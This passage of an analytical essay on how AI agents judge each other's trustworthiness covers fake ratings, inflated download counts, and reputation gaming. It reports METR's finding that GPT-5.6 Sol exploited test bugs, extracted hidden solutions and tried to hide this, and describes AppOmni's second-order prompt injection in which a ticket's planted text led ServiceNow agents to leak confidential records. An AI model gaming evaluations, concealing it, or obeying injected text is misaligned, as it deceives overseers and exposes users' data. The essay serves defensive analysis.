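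Near the top of the scale, lowering a mean takes fewer false ratings than raising it. By the same algebra, an attacker needs *n*(*m* − *t*) / *t* zeros, rounded up, to pull the mean of *n* ratings from *m* down to *t* or lower. Raising the average of 20 ratings from 85 to 90 takes ten ratings of 100, but pulling it from 95 to below 90 takes only two zeros. A threshold of 90 therefore makes it easy for an attacker to push a good competitor below the cutoff.

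### Ratings with no visible job behind them

On ERC-8004, a client can rate an agent without hiring it first. The client can attach evidence, such as a reference to a payment or task, but the registry neither requires nor checks it. Xiong and colleagues found that 98.7% of ratings on Ethereum, 99.3% on Base and 100% on BSC had no declared evidence.

A rating can be genuine without proof of payment attached, so the researchers also checked whether the raters on Base had ever made the kind of payment that x402 uses. x402 is a protocol that lets programs pay for web requests, generally in the digital dollar USDC. Only 6.2% of raters had made such a payment, and they wrote 5.1% of the ratings.

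The test counts any payment by the client, even one to someone other than the rated agent, but it misses clients who used a free agent or paid by a different method. The result shows that very few ratings on Base have a visible purchase behind them, but it is less clear whether very few followed a real job.

A separate analysis, *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, found that agents had so far rarely used the registry to rate each other and that ordinary wallets wrote most of the feedback.

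### Small fees and small stakes

A weak score can still be useful if nobody gains enough from attacking it. To estimate the value at stake, Xiong and colleagues added up, for each agent on Base, the x402 payments they could trace to that agent alone. Among agents with at least one such payment, the median total was $0.70 and the mean was $16.74. The median total is about 259 times the $0.0027 it costs to push the median agent over the threshold.

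Few people would commit fraud for seventy cents, however striking the ratio. Past income is also only a rough proxy for what an attacker could take. The totals omit payments through shared wallets and escrow accounts, so some agents have earned more than their totals show. Most agents in the registry have no recorded payments.

The fee for a rating doesn't rise with the value of the job it helps to win, so the low fee matters more for decisions like the one in the invoice example, where one diverted payment could cost €50,000.

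### Searching for Sybils

A new blockchain address usually needs a little of the chain's currency to pay fees, and somebody has to send it. Xiong and colleagues used this to look for Sybil identities by grouping raters whose first funds came from the same address. They also included indirect links, so if A first funded B and B first funded C, then B and C belong to the same group. An address that funded raters on two blockchains also connects those raters.

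| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Ratings without declared evidence | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Raters | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Raters flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged raters | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
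| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The last row is the most damaging because a relying agent that ignored every flagged rater would have no ratings left for most rated agents on BSC and Base. Where some ratings remained, removing the flagged ones lowered the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum but raised it by 9 on BSC.

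The BSC column reflects the activity of a very small group of people, or perhaps one program. The chain has only 76 raters, so 59.2% of them is 45 addresses, and those 45 submitted almost all the ratings. Twenty raters share one funder and submitted 21,863 ratings, about 74% of the chain's total. Nearly three quarters of those ratings were exactly 70.

On Base, 11,800 of the 28,592 rated agents had no registration file when the study ended, so it is unclear what their clients were rating.

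### Could the flags be wrong?

Wallets with the same funder can have different owners. Cryptocurrency exchanges often pay out many customers' withdrawals from the same few wallets, which look like any other wallets on the blockchain. Xiong and colleagues excluded funders that are smart contracts (programs that run on the blockchain), but they do not mention excluding exchanges. Two strangers who bought their first coins from the same exchange could therefore end up in one "coordinated" group.

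Legitimate platforms could cause the same problem. Nookplot, a platform on Base, received 6,975 agent identities at registration and transferred 6,909 of them to separate addresses. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that such a platform doesn't necessarily operate the agents it registers. If a platform also sent its users money for their first transaction fees, they would all share a funder, and an honest rating from any of them would be flagged.

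The payment records give some reason to take this seriously. On Base, 770 ratings declare a proof of payment, and the funding test flags 92.6% of them, the same share as for ratings with no evidence. Xiong and colleagues infer that a declared proof does not indicate whether a rating is genuine, since anyone can fill in the field. But 669 records on Base carry a payment reference that can be looked up, and 668 of these lead to a real USDC payment into the escrow account of one marketplace, the Agent Commerce Protocol. Since the test leaves only 57 of the 770 ratings unflagged, at least 611 of the flagged ratings must refer to a real payment.

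The raters may have been real customers whose wallets the same company or exchange had funded. One party may have traded with itself and recovered most of its money after fees. Or the raters may have copied the references from other people's payments, which are public. Checking whether each rater made the payment they cited would rule out some of these explanations, but the study doesn't report such a check.

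The 9-point rise on BSC is also strange if the flagged raters were promoting their own agents. It would make more sense if some of them belonged to an automated service that gives every agent a mediocre score. Several of the common tags on Base also sound like risk assessments. A service that rated thousands of agents from a dozen wallets would trigger the funding test even if it disclosed that it was a single service. Its ratings could still be worthless, and a relying agent would be wrong to count them as a dozen opinions.

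Other groups are much harder to explain innocently. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets through a smart contract. Each wallet gave ten scores of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of the 80 then never made another transaction. The funding test excludes smart-contract funders, so it would have missed this group on its own. Xiong and colleagues found the group by tracing who had operated the contract. Excluding exchange wallets as well would flag fewer innocent raters, but attackers could then evade the test by funding each fake client with a separate exchange withdrawal.

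The BSC result is solid evidence that the ratings aren't independent, because so few addresses wrote so many of them. The 90.6% on Base is better read as the share of raters with a shared funder, an unknown number of whom are fraudulent. Running the same test on ordinary Base wallets as a control group would help a lot. If it flagged 60% of them, the 90.6% would be much weaker evidence of fraud than if it flagged 5%.

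CryptoSlate reports that the ERC-8004 specification explicitly warns of Sybil attacks and spam in unfiltered rating summaries, which is why a relying agent has to name the raters it accepts. The designers expect other services to work out which raters are credible, but according to Xiong and colleagues, that layer doesn't exist yet. Until it does, the orchestrator has to judge the credibility of a few thousand unknown raters before it can evaluate a single unfamiliar agent.

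Xiong and colleagues also didn't measure what happened after the manipulation, so it is unknown whether any agent won work or anyone lost money because of a false score on ERC-8004.

### Download counts on ClawHub

Two experiments on ClawHub traced how an inflated number affected users. ClawHub is the public marketplace for add-ons to OpenClaw, the agent framework from the Discord experiment. These add-ons, called skills, are packages of instructions and sometimes scripts that an agent installs and runs. They are different from the skills in an agent card.

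In January 2026, the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly published a skill with a harmless backdoor on the marketplace, which was then called ClawdHub. He told The Stack that he had raised the skill's download count to over 4,000 by requesting the same address in a loop. The site didn't limit requests or check whether the same person was downloading repeatedly. The skill, "What Would Elon Do", showed users a message that they had been hacked, according to 404 Media. Developers in seven countries downloaded it before he stopped the experiment.

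By March, ClawHub's normal download process limited requests and counted the same user or internet address only once an hour for each skill. *Hijacking trust*, a report by the identity security company Silverfort, describes how the company's researchers got around both protections. A developer had mistakenly made the function that increased the download count public, so anyone could call it directly, without logging in, as often as they liked.

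Silverfort's researchers published a skill for managing Outlook email and calendars, with a hidden function that sent the user's name and network domain to Silverfort. They then requested more than 20,000 fake downloads, which took the skill to the top of its category within minutes. Over the next six days it ran about 3,900 times in more than 50 cities, including at several public companies. The researchers reported the flaw that allowed the fake downloads on 16 March, and the OpenClaw team fixed it in under 24 hours.

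The 3,900 figure counts executions, and one busy agent could run the skill many times a day, so the number of victims may have been much smaller. Silverfort also didn't publish an identical skill with an accurate count, so it's unclear how many people would have installed this one anyway. An Outlook add-on is fairly useful, but a brand-new skill from an unknown publisher would probably not have spread so fast from the bottom of the list.

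The researchers also asked an OpenClaw agent to choose a skill for email and calendar tasks. The agent searched ClawHub, which scores each result partly on how well the text matches and partly on downloads. It picked the malicious skill and explained that it had the highest score. This was a single demonstration, but the code makes the mechanism clear. The search had already included the download count in a score that looked like a measure of quality, so the agent never had to decide whether to trust the count.

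Fake downloads can also lead to real ones. Once people and agents started to install the skill because of its rank, some of the counted downloads were real, and any later user who checked would have found that the skill had real users.

Even an accurate count wouldn't show that a skill is safe. ClawHub added two malware scanners after reports of malicious skills in February, but between February and May Unit 42 found five malicious skills that ClawHub hadn't blocked. One had an inflated file size that exceeded the scanners' limit.

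### Benchmark scores and cheating

A tester's decision about what counts as a correct answer can change a benchmark result enormously, even though a benchmark seems like a better basis for trust because the tester chooses the tasks and marks the answers. The clearest example is the June 2026 test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

METR measures a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, at which the model's success rate falls to half. It estimates this by giving the model more than 100 software tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. METR (2026) wrote that GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had evaluated with its standard setup. According to The Decoder, the model exploited bugs in the test environment, extracted hidden solutions and tried to hide what it had done.

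METR normally counts a run with cheating as a failure, which gave GPT-5.6 Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours. According to Transformer, this is about the same as an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. When METR counted the cheating runs as successes, the estimate rose to more than 270 hours, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports. Scoring the same answers differently made the estimate at least 23 times as large. The higher estimate is far longer than any task in the test, so it relies heavily on extrapolation. METR considers none of the estimates a reliable measure of what the model can do.

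METR, an outside organisation with unusual access, including to the model's raw reasoning, tested the model carefully and reported the cheating along with the numbers. But a directory entry would have room for only one number. An operator whose agent used GPT-5.6 Sol could list "270 hours" and cite a real evaluation. An orchestrator comparing entries would then rank that agent far above competitors whose models hadn't cheated.

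The higher number is the worse guide to trust because it includes full credit for finding loopholes and hiding the evidence, which a company wouldn't want from an agent that can release payments. The 11.3-hour figure may understate ability, since the model might have solved some tasks honestly if it hadn't cheated on them.

Outside testers aren't fully independent either. OpenAI gave METR the access it needed, but OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post before publication because it involved sensitive information. This requirement doesn't show that OpenAI changed the findings, which were unfavorable. However, an agent relying on a score labeled "independently evaluated" can't tell from the label what conditions the tester accepted.

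Even a sound benchmark result for a model is only indirect evidence about an agent built on it, because the agent's operator also chooses its instructions, tools and permissions. To check the figure, the orchestrator would have to test Quillbrook itself, preferably on invoices that Quillbrook's operator hasn't seen.

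## Age and past conduct

Quillbrook's directory entry lists it as "Active for 14 months". A relying agent might give weight to that because a long history takes time to build and an operator who steals a payment loses that history.

These two reasons concern different people. Whoever opened the account did the waiting, while whoever controls it now faces the possible loss. That loss also matters only if the bad record follows the operator. If Quillbrook's operator can steal a payment on Monday and start again as "Larkmoor Invoices" on Tuesday, the threat of a ruined reputation does little to deter them. This is called whitewashing, and whether it is worthwhile depends on how everyone else treats newcomers.

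### Why newcomers pay

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 1999; journal version 2001) is the standard analysis. It models a large group of players who are paired at random each round. If both cooperate, each gets 1. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 and the victim loses 1. If both cheat, each gets 0. Everyone can see the full history of every name, but players can freely take a new name and then look exactly like newcomers. Each round, a fraction α of the players leaves for good and is replaced by an equal number of new players.

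When names are permanent, players can easily sustain cooperation by following one rule: cooperate with everyone except a player who broke the rule in the previous round. The rule stops working when players can change names freely, because a player can cheat, collect the extra unit of payoff and come back as a stranger with whom everyone cooperates.

The group could, in theory, sustain cooperation by threatening to stop cooperating altogether as soon as anyone cheats. But a single mistake or malicious player would then end cooperation for everyone. Friedman and Resnick assume that players occasionally do the opposite of what they intended, and in a large group someone does so almost every round.

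In the arrangement that survives, veterans distrust newcomers and cheat them some of the time, and newcomers put up with it until they are veterans themselves. Friedman and Resnick call this paying dues. If α is 0.1, so that players stay for ten rounds on average, then by their formula veterans cheat newcomers in about 58% of their meetings (in a large group where mistakes are very rare). That is just enough to deter veterans from cheating each other, because a veteran who does so gains one unit now and can expect to lose one unit by starting again under a new name.

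The dues are wasteful. When a veteran cheats a newcomer, the pair earns 2 − 1 = 1 between them, where cooperation would have earned them 2. Averaged over the whole group, the payoff per round falls from 1 to

1 − α / (2 − α),

which is about 0.95 when α is 0.1. The loss falls on people who have just arrived and done nothing wrong. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other equilibrium does significantly better when the group is large and mistakes are rare, so a group can't avoid the cost by being more welcoming.

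They also found dues in real markets, where newcomers had to accept worse terms until they had a reputation. Some eBay sellers waited for a new buyer's cheque to clear before posting the goods, but shipped to established buyers immediately. When people traded cards for the game Magic, the one without a reputation had to send their card first. A new agent could likewise work unpaid for a trial period, or accept payment only after the client has checked the results.

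IOU arrangements like these work when the dues are roughly as large as the gain from cheating, which the model sets at one unit. If an agent could divert a €50,000 payment, dues that large would keep out almost every honest newcomer. The model also assumes that everyone sees everyone else's true history, which the ratings on ERC-8004 clearly don't provide.

### Fees and single identities

Friedman and Resnick object to charging an entry fee for each new name, a seemingly simpler alternative to hazing, because people value money differently. In their example, α is again 0.1, so a full stay of cooperation is worth 10 units, and each unit of money matters only a hundredth as much to wealthy players as to poor ones. A fee must exceed 100 units to deter a wealthy player from cheating and re-registering, but no poor player will pay 100 to gain 10. A fee on agent registrations would have the same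 problem if the likely attackers had more money than the small operators the market wants to attract.

Their preferred solution is a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier. An intermediary checks who a person is and certifies one pseudonym for them in each setting, such as one auction site or a set of support groups. It uses a blind signature, a cryptographic technique that lets it certify the pseudonym without seeing it, so it can't later connect the pseudonym to the person. Players distrust anyone who uses another name, and the group returns to nearly full cooperation without charging newcomers.

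Limiting each participant to one identifier is harder with agents, because one company may have good reasons to run a thousand of them. The identifier would have to belong to the company, which could get another by setting up a subsidiary. Friedman and Resnick warned of a similar gap in 1999, when they wrote that somebody could collect extra identifiers by using other people's identities.

### Old accounts that never did anything

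In Friedman and Resnick's model, a newcomer is a name with no recorded actions, however long it has existed. If a directory shows only a registration date, users can judge whether an agent is new only by its age. An attacker can register a few hundred names today, leave them unused for a year and then present them as year-old agents.

Many identities on the ERC-8004 registry are idle. An agent has no registration file until its owner supplies a link to one, and *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* treats an agent as activated once it has its first link. By 13 May 2026, 53% of identities on Ethereum, 37% on Base and 9% on BSC had never been activated, roughly 44,000 in total. Registering in bulk is also easy. On Ethereum, nearly half of all agents were registered in batches of up to 182.

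There is little sign so far that anyone is ageing these names for later use. Of the agents that started empty and later received a link, more than 90% on Ethereum and BSC, and about 84% on Base, received it within a day. But the data cover less than four months, so they could hardly show a plan to wait a year. Xiong and colleagues also point out that reserving a name early can be innocent.

Over 13,000 agents registered on Ethereum on the day ERC-8004 launched, about 40% of all those registered there by mid-May. They will always be among the oldest agents on that registry, whatever they turn out to be. Xiong and colleagues recommend a standard test of whether an agent is live, with inactive ones hidden from search. This would hide empty entries, but an owner could still fill in an old one shortly before using it. A relying agent would do better to count age from the first job it can confirm.

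### Buying and stealing a record

An attacker can buy an established identity instead of waiting to build one. Under ERC-8004, a draft Ethereum standard, an agent changes hands with its token and keeps its ratings, because clients file feedback under the agent's number and the registry looks it up by the same number. The draft has no rule that clears the feedback after a transfer or marks it as belonging to an earlier owner. The buyer can also replace the registration file, so that the old number and ratings lead to completely different software.

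When an agent is transferred, the deployed version clears only the wallet that receives the agent's payments, which presumably stops the buyer's income from going to the seller. Xiong and colleagues describe no equivalent rule for ratings that would protect the agent's next client.

Transfers are public on a blockchain, so a careful relying agent could find the date of the last one and count only the ratings after it. This check would raise some false alarms, because platforms also transfer tokens for ordinary reasons. For example, a service called Execution Market transferred 125 of the 194 identities it had received to 40 other addresses.

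Another draft standard from Ethereum goes further and makes inheritance the rule. It lets agents record their trust in names from the Ethereum Name Service, which gives blockchain addresses readable names. When a name changes hands, the new owner inherits the trust others placed in it. The draft acknowledges this risk and recommends short expiry dates, which limit part of it but would do little to stop an attacker who needs only a day.

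*Trustless Agents Plus* (TAP), a proposal on an Ethereum research forum, would block every transfer of an agent's token so that nobody can sell a reputation to a successor who didn't earn it. A seller could still hand over the private key that controls the account, or sell the company that holds it. The buyer of a key has to trust the seller not to keep a copy, which should lower the price.

There is a reasonable argument for letting people sell names. An operator about to retire has no further use for a good record, and so has little reason to behave well in the last week. If they can sell the record, they have a reason to protect it until the end. Friedman and Resnick mention a 1999 model by Steven Tadelis in which more skilled sellers can sell their names to less skilled ones, which makes names less informative but not useless. Tadelis was interested in skill, though, and a buyer who intends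 to steal can recover the price of the name with one large enough payment.

Theft of an identity is worse for the relying agent than a sale. The honest owner behaved well because misconduct would have put fourteen months of work at risk. The thief did none of that work and will probably lose access as soon as the owner notices, so the thief's best plan is to use the identity quickly. During that time, clients are more willing to hand over something valuable because of the long record.

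### Counting good and bad jobs

Even if Quillbrook has had the same owner throughout, its good conduct so far may be preparation for a theft. The beta reputation score is a useful way to see how this works, because it is simple and many later systems build on it. If an agent has *r* recorded successes and *s* recorded failures, its score is

(*r* + 1) / (*r* + *s* + 2).

An agent's score can be calculated as (successful jobs + 1) / (total jobs + 2). This is the estimated probability that its next job will go well, if we start with no opinion about the agent. The added 1 and 2 give an unknown agent a score of 0.5 and prevent a single success from producing a perfect score.

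Suppose Quillbrook has handled 98 invoices properly, so its score is 99/100 = 0.99, and the orchestrator accepts any agent with a score of at least 0.95. Quillbrook now diverts a payment, and its score falls to 99/101, or 0.98. Three more diverted payments lower it to 0.971, 0.961 and 0.952, all still acceptable. Only the fifth takes it below the threshold, to 0.943.

After that it can earn its way back. Salehi-Abari and White (2010), in *Trust Models and Con-Man Agents*, studied an agent that behaves well until its score reaches a threshold *T*, cheats once, and repeats the cycle. They proved that under the beta score it needs

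*T* / (1 − *T*)

good actions for each betrayal, which is 19 when *T* is 0.95. The number stays the same however often the agent has cheated before, and the attacker doesn't need to know anything about the victim's settings.

An agent that cheats once in every 20 jobs is 95% reliable, which meets the orchestrator's threshold, but an attacker can choose which job to cheat on. A misread invoice that costs €5 and a theft of €50,000 each add 1 to *s*, so the attacker can do 19 small jobs honestly and then steal on a large twentieth job.

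The formula could count euros instead of jobs. If Quillbrook had handled 98 invoices of €100 each and then diverted €50,000, its score would fall to about 0.16. The lower score would protect the next client, but the orchestrator would already have lost the money. To prevent the theft, the orchestrator has to limit how much money an agent with a record of small jobs can handle.

The beta score also makes whitewashing easy. A new agent reaches 0.95 after 18 successes, while an exposed cheat whose score was at the threshold needs 19 to recover from its latest betrayal.

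### Forgetting the distant past

A natural reply is that old successes shouldn't protect an agent forever. The score can discount them by multiplying *r* and *s* by some factor below 1 before it adds each new result. With a factor of 0.9, a long perfect record adds up to

1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 10

successes, and the score settles at 11/12, or about 0.92. One failure leaves *r* = 9 and *s* = 1, so the score drops to 10/12, or 0.83. That is a much sharper reaction than the fall from 0.99 to 0.98. But the failure fades as well, and ten honest jobs later the score is back up to about 0.89.

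| Discount factor per job | Score after a long perfect record | After one failure | After ten more honest jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

If a reputation system discounts past conduct quickly, a betrayal lowers an agent's score at once, but the score recovers almost as fast. Slower discounting makes the effect last longer, but the initial drop is small. Fast discounting also limits how high a score can go, so the system can't require a very high one. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, no agent can reach 0.95, even after a million perfect jobs.

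Forgetting also makes a long history nearly worthless. With the same factor, a newcomer reaches 0.91 after 22 successful jobs, almost level with an agent that has worked perfectly for years. An operator who abandons a bad name therefore loses about 22 jobs' worth of standing, so forgetting reduces the penalty for whitewashing even though it is meant to increase the penalty for betrayal.

Salehi-Abari and White found a similar pattern in two published trust models, Regret and FIRE, which give more weight to recent events. They ran simulations with one trusting agent and one con-man. With the shortest memory they tried in FIRE, trust dropped steeply after each betrayal, but five good actions restored it. With a memory eight times as long, it took eight good actions. They proved that a con-man can exploit both models indefinitely, although against FIRE it has to know how fast the model discounts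 older events.

Their own scheme, AER, makes each betrayal harder to recover from than the last. Every betrayal shrinks the gain from later good actions and raises the penalty for the next betrayal, so no fixed cycle of good and bad actions can exploit the scheme forever. But the number of good actions needed to recover rises without limit, and honest agents make mistakes too. An agent that misreads one invoice in a hundred would eventually need more than a hundred good jobs to recover from each error, and would spend most of its time distrusted. It could escape by taking a new name, so AER still needs Friedman and Resnick's permanent identities.

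### Cheats that play by the rules

Kerr and Cohen (2009), in *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, tested whether attacks of this kind work against published trust models. Designers had usually evaluated their models against agents that cheated at random, but Kerr and Cohen used attackers that planned their cheating. These attackers only chose when to be honest and when to open a new account. They didn't hack anything or submit false ratings.

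The simulated market had 100 buyers and 750 sellers. A third of the sellers were honest, a third cheated at random half the time, and the rest followed the attack under study. Buyers learned the outcome of a purchase after 14 days. To make things easy for the trust models, Kerr and Cohen had buyers always report truthfully and, where a model used reports, share them with everyone. They tested five models, including the beta score.

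Several of the weaknesses they exploited are familiar from the invoice example. Building a record on small sales and cheating on large ones is what they call "value imbalance", and whitewashing is "re-entry". They also describe three that depend on timing:

- *Reputation lag*: a seller can keep cheating until the first complaint arrives. If Quillbrook handles 20 invoices a day and suppliers take 14 days to notice a missing payment, it can divert 280 payments before its score moves at all.
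- *Initial window*: a buyer who relies only on personal experience has no protection until it has some.
- *Exit*: a seller who is leaving the market has no further use for a good name and can cheat as much as possible on the way out.

Kerr and Cohen report that their attackers cheated successfully against several of the models without knowing which model was in use or even its type. They also found, unexpectedly, that a seller can win an unfair share of sales and interfere with the trust system by flooding the market with offers. They conclude that keeping a model's workings secret does not protect it.

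A market in which two thirds of the sellers are dishonest is rather extreme. Kerr and Cohen reply that successful cheating attracts more cheats, and that a trust system shouldn't fail in the very conditions it exists to handle. That seems fair, but the experiment is still better evidence that the attacks are possible than of how much they would earn in a mostly honest market. The sellers were simple programs with fixed strategies, and the buyers followed formulas. An LLM reading the same records might be either more or less suspicious than those buyers.

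The exit problem is the hardest of these to fix with a better formula, because fourteen months of good conduct contain no information about whether Quillbrook's operator plans to leave next week.

### Two years of honest work: XZ Utils

The best-known real example of an attacker patiently building trust before betraying it involves a human contributor, or a group posing as one. XZ Utils is a set of free data-compression tools included in most Linux systems. In 2021 somebody using the name Jia Tan began sending the project useful patches. Other accounts, possibly run by the same people, complained that the volunteer maintainer was too slow and pressed him to share the work. Jia Tan gradually gained more authority and eventually began publishing releases.

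Two releases in February and March 2024 contained a backdoor that could have let its makers run commands on some Linux servers through the remote login software. Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, discovered it in late March after noticing that logins were using more processor time than they should. By then the releases had reached mostly test versions of Linux.

The xz Utils case shows that at least one attacker was willing to do more than two years of real work for a single opportunity. Jia Tan's record was mostly accurate, and a score based on it would have been high. Freund found the backdoor by examining what the software was doing, and the contributor's history would not have helped him.

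We can learn less from the XZ Utils case about how often agents will build trust and then abuse it. XZ Utils had no reputation score, and an overstretched volunteer came to trust Jia Tan over many months of emails. Attackers who use agents may have an advantage over Jia Tan, who had to spend years on one project. An operator can run a hundred honest agents at once and get paid for their work while they build trust.

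### New software under an old name

An agent can also become dangerous even if its owner's intentions don't change, because a new model, edited instructions or an updated tool can make it behave differently while its old ratings remain. If the operator edits the ERC-8004 registration file, the change leaves a public trace, but clients can't detect a switch to a new model on the operator's own server without proof of which software is running.

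The postmark-mcp package shows how sudden such a change can be. It was an MCP server that let AI agents send email through the Postmark service, and its developer had no connection to Postmark. In September 2025, Koi Security reported that fifteen versions had worked normally and that version 1.0.16 added a line of code that secretly copied every email to an outside address. Anyone who had checked an earlier version and then accepted updates automatically would have received the new one under the same name.

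This case is closer to the agent case than XZ Utils is, because agents were using the tool. But the agents may not have chosen it, since people often install such packages for them. The package also shared its name with Postmark's own software, so some users probably relied more on the company's name than on the package's fifteen versions. The number of versions also doesn't show how long a package has existed, because a developer can publish several in a day.

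Putting a date on trust information helps with only part of this. Hood (2026), in *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification*, an early draft for a proposed agent protocol, requires every trust score to carry the time at which its issuer, which Hood compares to a credit bureau, calculated it. A relying agent could then reject an old score. But an issuer can calculate a score today from jobs that last month's model did, and the timestamp would show only today's date.

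Hu and Rong's rule of putting an agent back on probation after each major update would help, but if Quillbrook updated its model every month, it would never build up much of a record. An operator could avoid this by putting off updates, including the ones that fix security flaws.

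## Team membership and delegated authority

Quillbrook's directory entry ends with "Member of the finance team". A person who joins a finance department gets a login and colleagues who answer their questions, but usually still needs a manager's approval to pay a large bill. Agent teams can lack this approval step, and other agents may act on a member's request simply because it comes from inside the team.

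### From membership to trust

Shared credentials are the most direct way for an agent to gain authority through team membership. If every agent on the finance team logs in to the payment system with the same key, the system can't tell them apart, so the agent that sorts receipts can do anything the key allows. People also lend agents their own logins. *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026), by a group from the OpenID Foundation, an identity standards body, describes credential sharing between humans and agents as the most pressing security threat to agent systems. It reports that private equity firms have given AI assistants a partner's login to email and merger documents, and that insurers let agents decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. The logs then record the agents' actions as a human's. The paper gives no figures on how common these practices are.

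Agents with separate logins can still gain from each other's access if they can find and call their teammates. Suppose ten agents have permissions *P*₁ to *P*₁₀, and any of them may call any other. An attacker who takes control of the weakest one can then try to use everything in

*P*₁ ∪ *P*₂ ∪ … ∪ *P*₁₀.

If an administrator adds an agent that can release payments to a team of ten, the other ten can now request payments too. The administrator may well think that only the new agent has gained a permission.

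The receiving agent also has to decide how to treat a teammate's message. An encrypted connection can show that the message came from the teammate, but not whether the teammate is repeating something from a stranger's email. According to the OpenID Foundation group, current multi-agent systems often have only this connection-level protection and don't pass on any information about who made the original request.

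A requester's team membership isn't enough to decide whether an agent should carry out a particular request. Suppose Quillbrook asks a payments agent to send €4,000 to a supplier's new bank account. The team list confirms that Quillbrook is a member, but it doesn't show whether anyone approved the invoice or who changed the account number.

When an agent serves several people, it can be unclear whose permissions should apply. The OpenID group gives the example of an agent in a chat channel of twelve people with different levels of access. If the agent may open only what all twelve may open, one junior member would keep it out of the payroll files. If it may open whatever any of them may open, the junior member can read the payroll by asking the agent. OAuth, the usual standard for giving an application limited access to someone's account, doesn't settle which rule to use, because it was designed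 for one owner and one application.

### The ServiceNow case

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to run internal services such as IT help desks, and Now Assist is its AI product. In November 2025 the security company AppOmni published an attack on Now Assist in which one agent recruited a more powerful agent on its team. Aaron Costello, then AppOmni's head of security research, had found the attack earlier that year.

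Three default settings made the attack possible. Both available language models supported agent discovery, which lets agents find others to help with a task. When an administrator published several agents to the same chat channel, the platform put them in one team and marked each as discoverable. Costello writes that administrators often don't realise the agents have been grouped.

He published several of ServiceNow's ready-made agents to a channel that only an administrator could use. One read help-desk tickets to categorise them, and another could read, create and update records. He then created an ordinary user who could open tickets but not read anyone else's. As that user, he filed a ticket with visible instructions to agents in its description.

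The trap worked when the administrator asked for help with the ticket. The first agent read the description and treated it as part of its task. This added steps the agent couldn't perform itself, so the platform searched the team for one that could and enlisted the agent that managed records. The contents of a confidential ticket ended up in the ordinary user's own ticket, where that user could read them.

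This is a second-order prompt injection, in which the attacker leaves text where somebody else's agent will later read it. ServiceNow's built-in protection against prompt injection was enabled throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user the administrator role and to email record contents to an outside address.

The agents ran with the permissions of the administrator who had started the conversation, not those of the user who had written the ticket. Using the permissions of whoever starts the conversation is normally sensible. If the ordinary user had asked an agent for the confidential ticket, the access controls that stopped the user from opening it should also have stopped the agent. But the rule doesn't account for requests in text that an agent reads during the conversation, which is where the harmful request came from here.

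ServiceNow told AppOmni that the behaviour was intended. This is accurate in the narrow sense that every agent stayed within its configuration, but that configuration was the default, so a customer who had never thought about agent teams would still have had one. The Hacker News (2025) reports that ServiceNow later updated its documentation to describe the risks more clearly.

AppOmni recommends running tools that can alter records or send email in supervised mode, so that a person reviews each action first. It also advises administrators to leave off a system setting, disabled by default, that makes all of an agent's tools run without supervision as soon as any one of them does. It further recommends splitting agents into small teams that each contain only what one task requires, and monitoring what agents do and the messages they send each other.

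Smaller teams seem the most dependable of these measures. If the ticket reader's team had not included the records agent, the ticket reader would have had no other agent to enlist. AppOmni acknowledges that a successful injection could still misuse the remaining teammates' capabilities. Supervision would also have stopped this attack if the administrator had read the request carefully, but people who see hundreds of approval requests tend to approve them without reading them carefully. The OpenID group calls this consent fatigue and prefers rules that people set in advance.

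This was one researcher's demonstration on a system he set up himself. AppOmni reports no success rate and no count of customers with these settings. It also has a commercial interest, since on 19 November it announced a product for blocking such attacks (AppOmni, 2025). Still, the main finding depends on documented settings that any ServiceNow customer can check, and ServiceNow didn't dispute it.

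### The confused deputy

Computer security has called this the confused deputy problem since 1988, when Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* described an accident at the computing company Tymshare about eleven years earlier. A compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write files in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. The directory also held the company's billing file. Users could choose the file where the compiler saved debugging output, and one of them entered the name of the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system allowed it to overwrite the billing records.

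A confused deputy is a program induced to use its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. Hardy traces the problem in his example to a compiler that had authority from both the user who ran it and the company that installed it, but had no way to state which one it was using. The compiler could be made to reject certain file names, but the company would have to update the list whenever it added a sensitive file. Tymshare instead let programs declare which of their two authorities a request relied on, though some programs soon needed more than two.

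Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both identify a thing and grant permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name. A user with no access to the billing file has no capability for it to give, so the problem can't arise.

In the invoice example, the payments agent is the likely deputy. A supplier, who has no authority over the company's money, writes on an invoice that an overdue balance should go to a new account. Quillbrook reads this and passes it to the payments agent as a request from the finance team. The payments agent has permission to release payments, so the bank accepts its instruction. Nobody has stolen a key or broken a rule, but the system checked only whether the payments agent may pay. It needed to check whether anyone entitled to spend the money had asked for this payment.

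With capabilities, a manager's approval of an invoice would create a reference to one payment, with the amount and account fixed. Quillbrook would pass that reference to the payments agent, which would have no general power to pay. The supplier couldn't create a valid reference, whatever it wrote on the invoice.

Capabilities help less if an agent holds many at once. Hardy's compiler was ordinary code, so a programmer could decide which capability it would use for which file. A language model makes that choice while reading text, some of which may come from an attacker. To protect an agent like the ServiceNow ticket reader, capabilities would have to give it access only to the ticket it was categorising, not to everything the administrator could open.

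### Why trust doesn't pass along a chain

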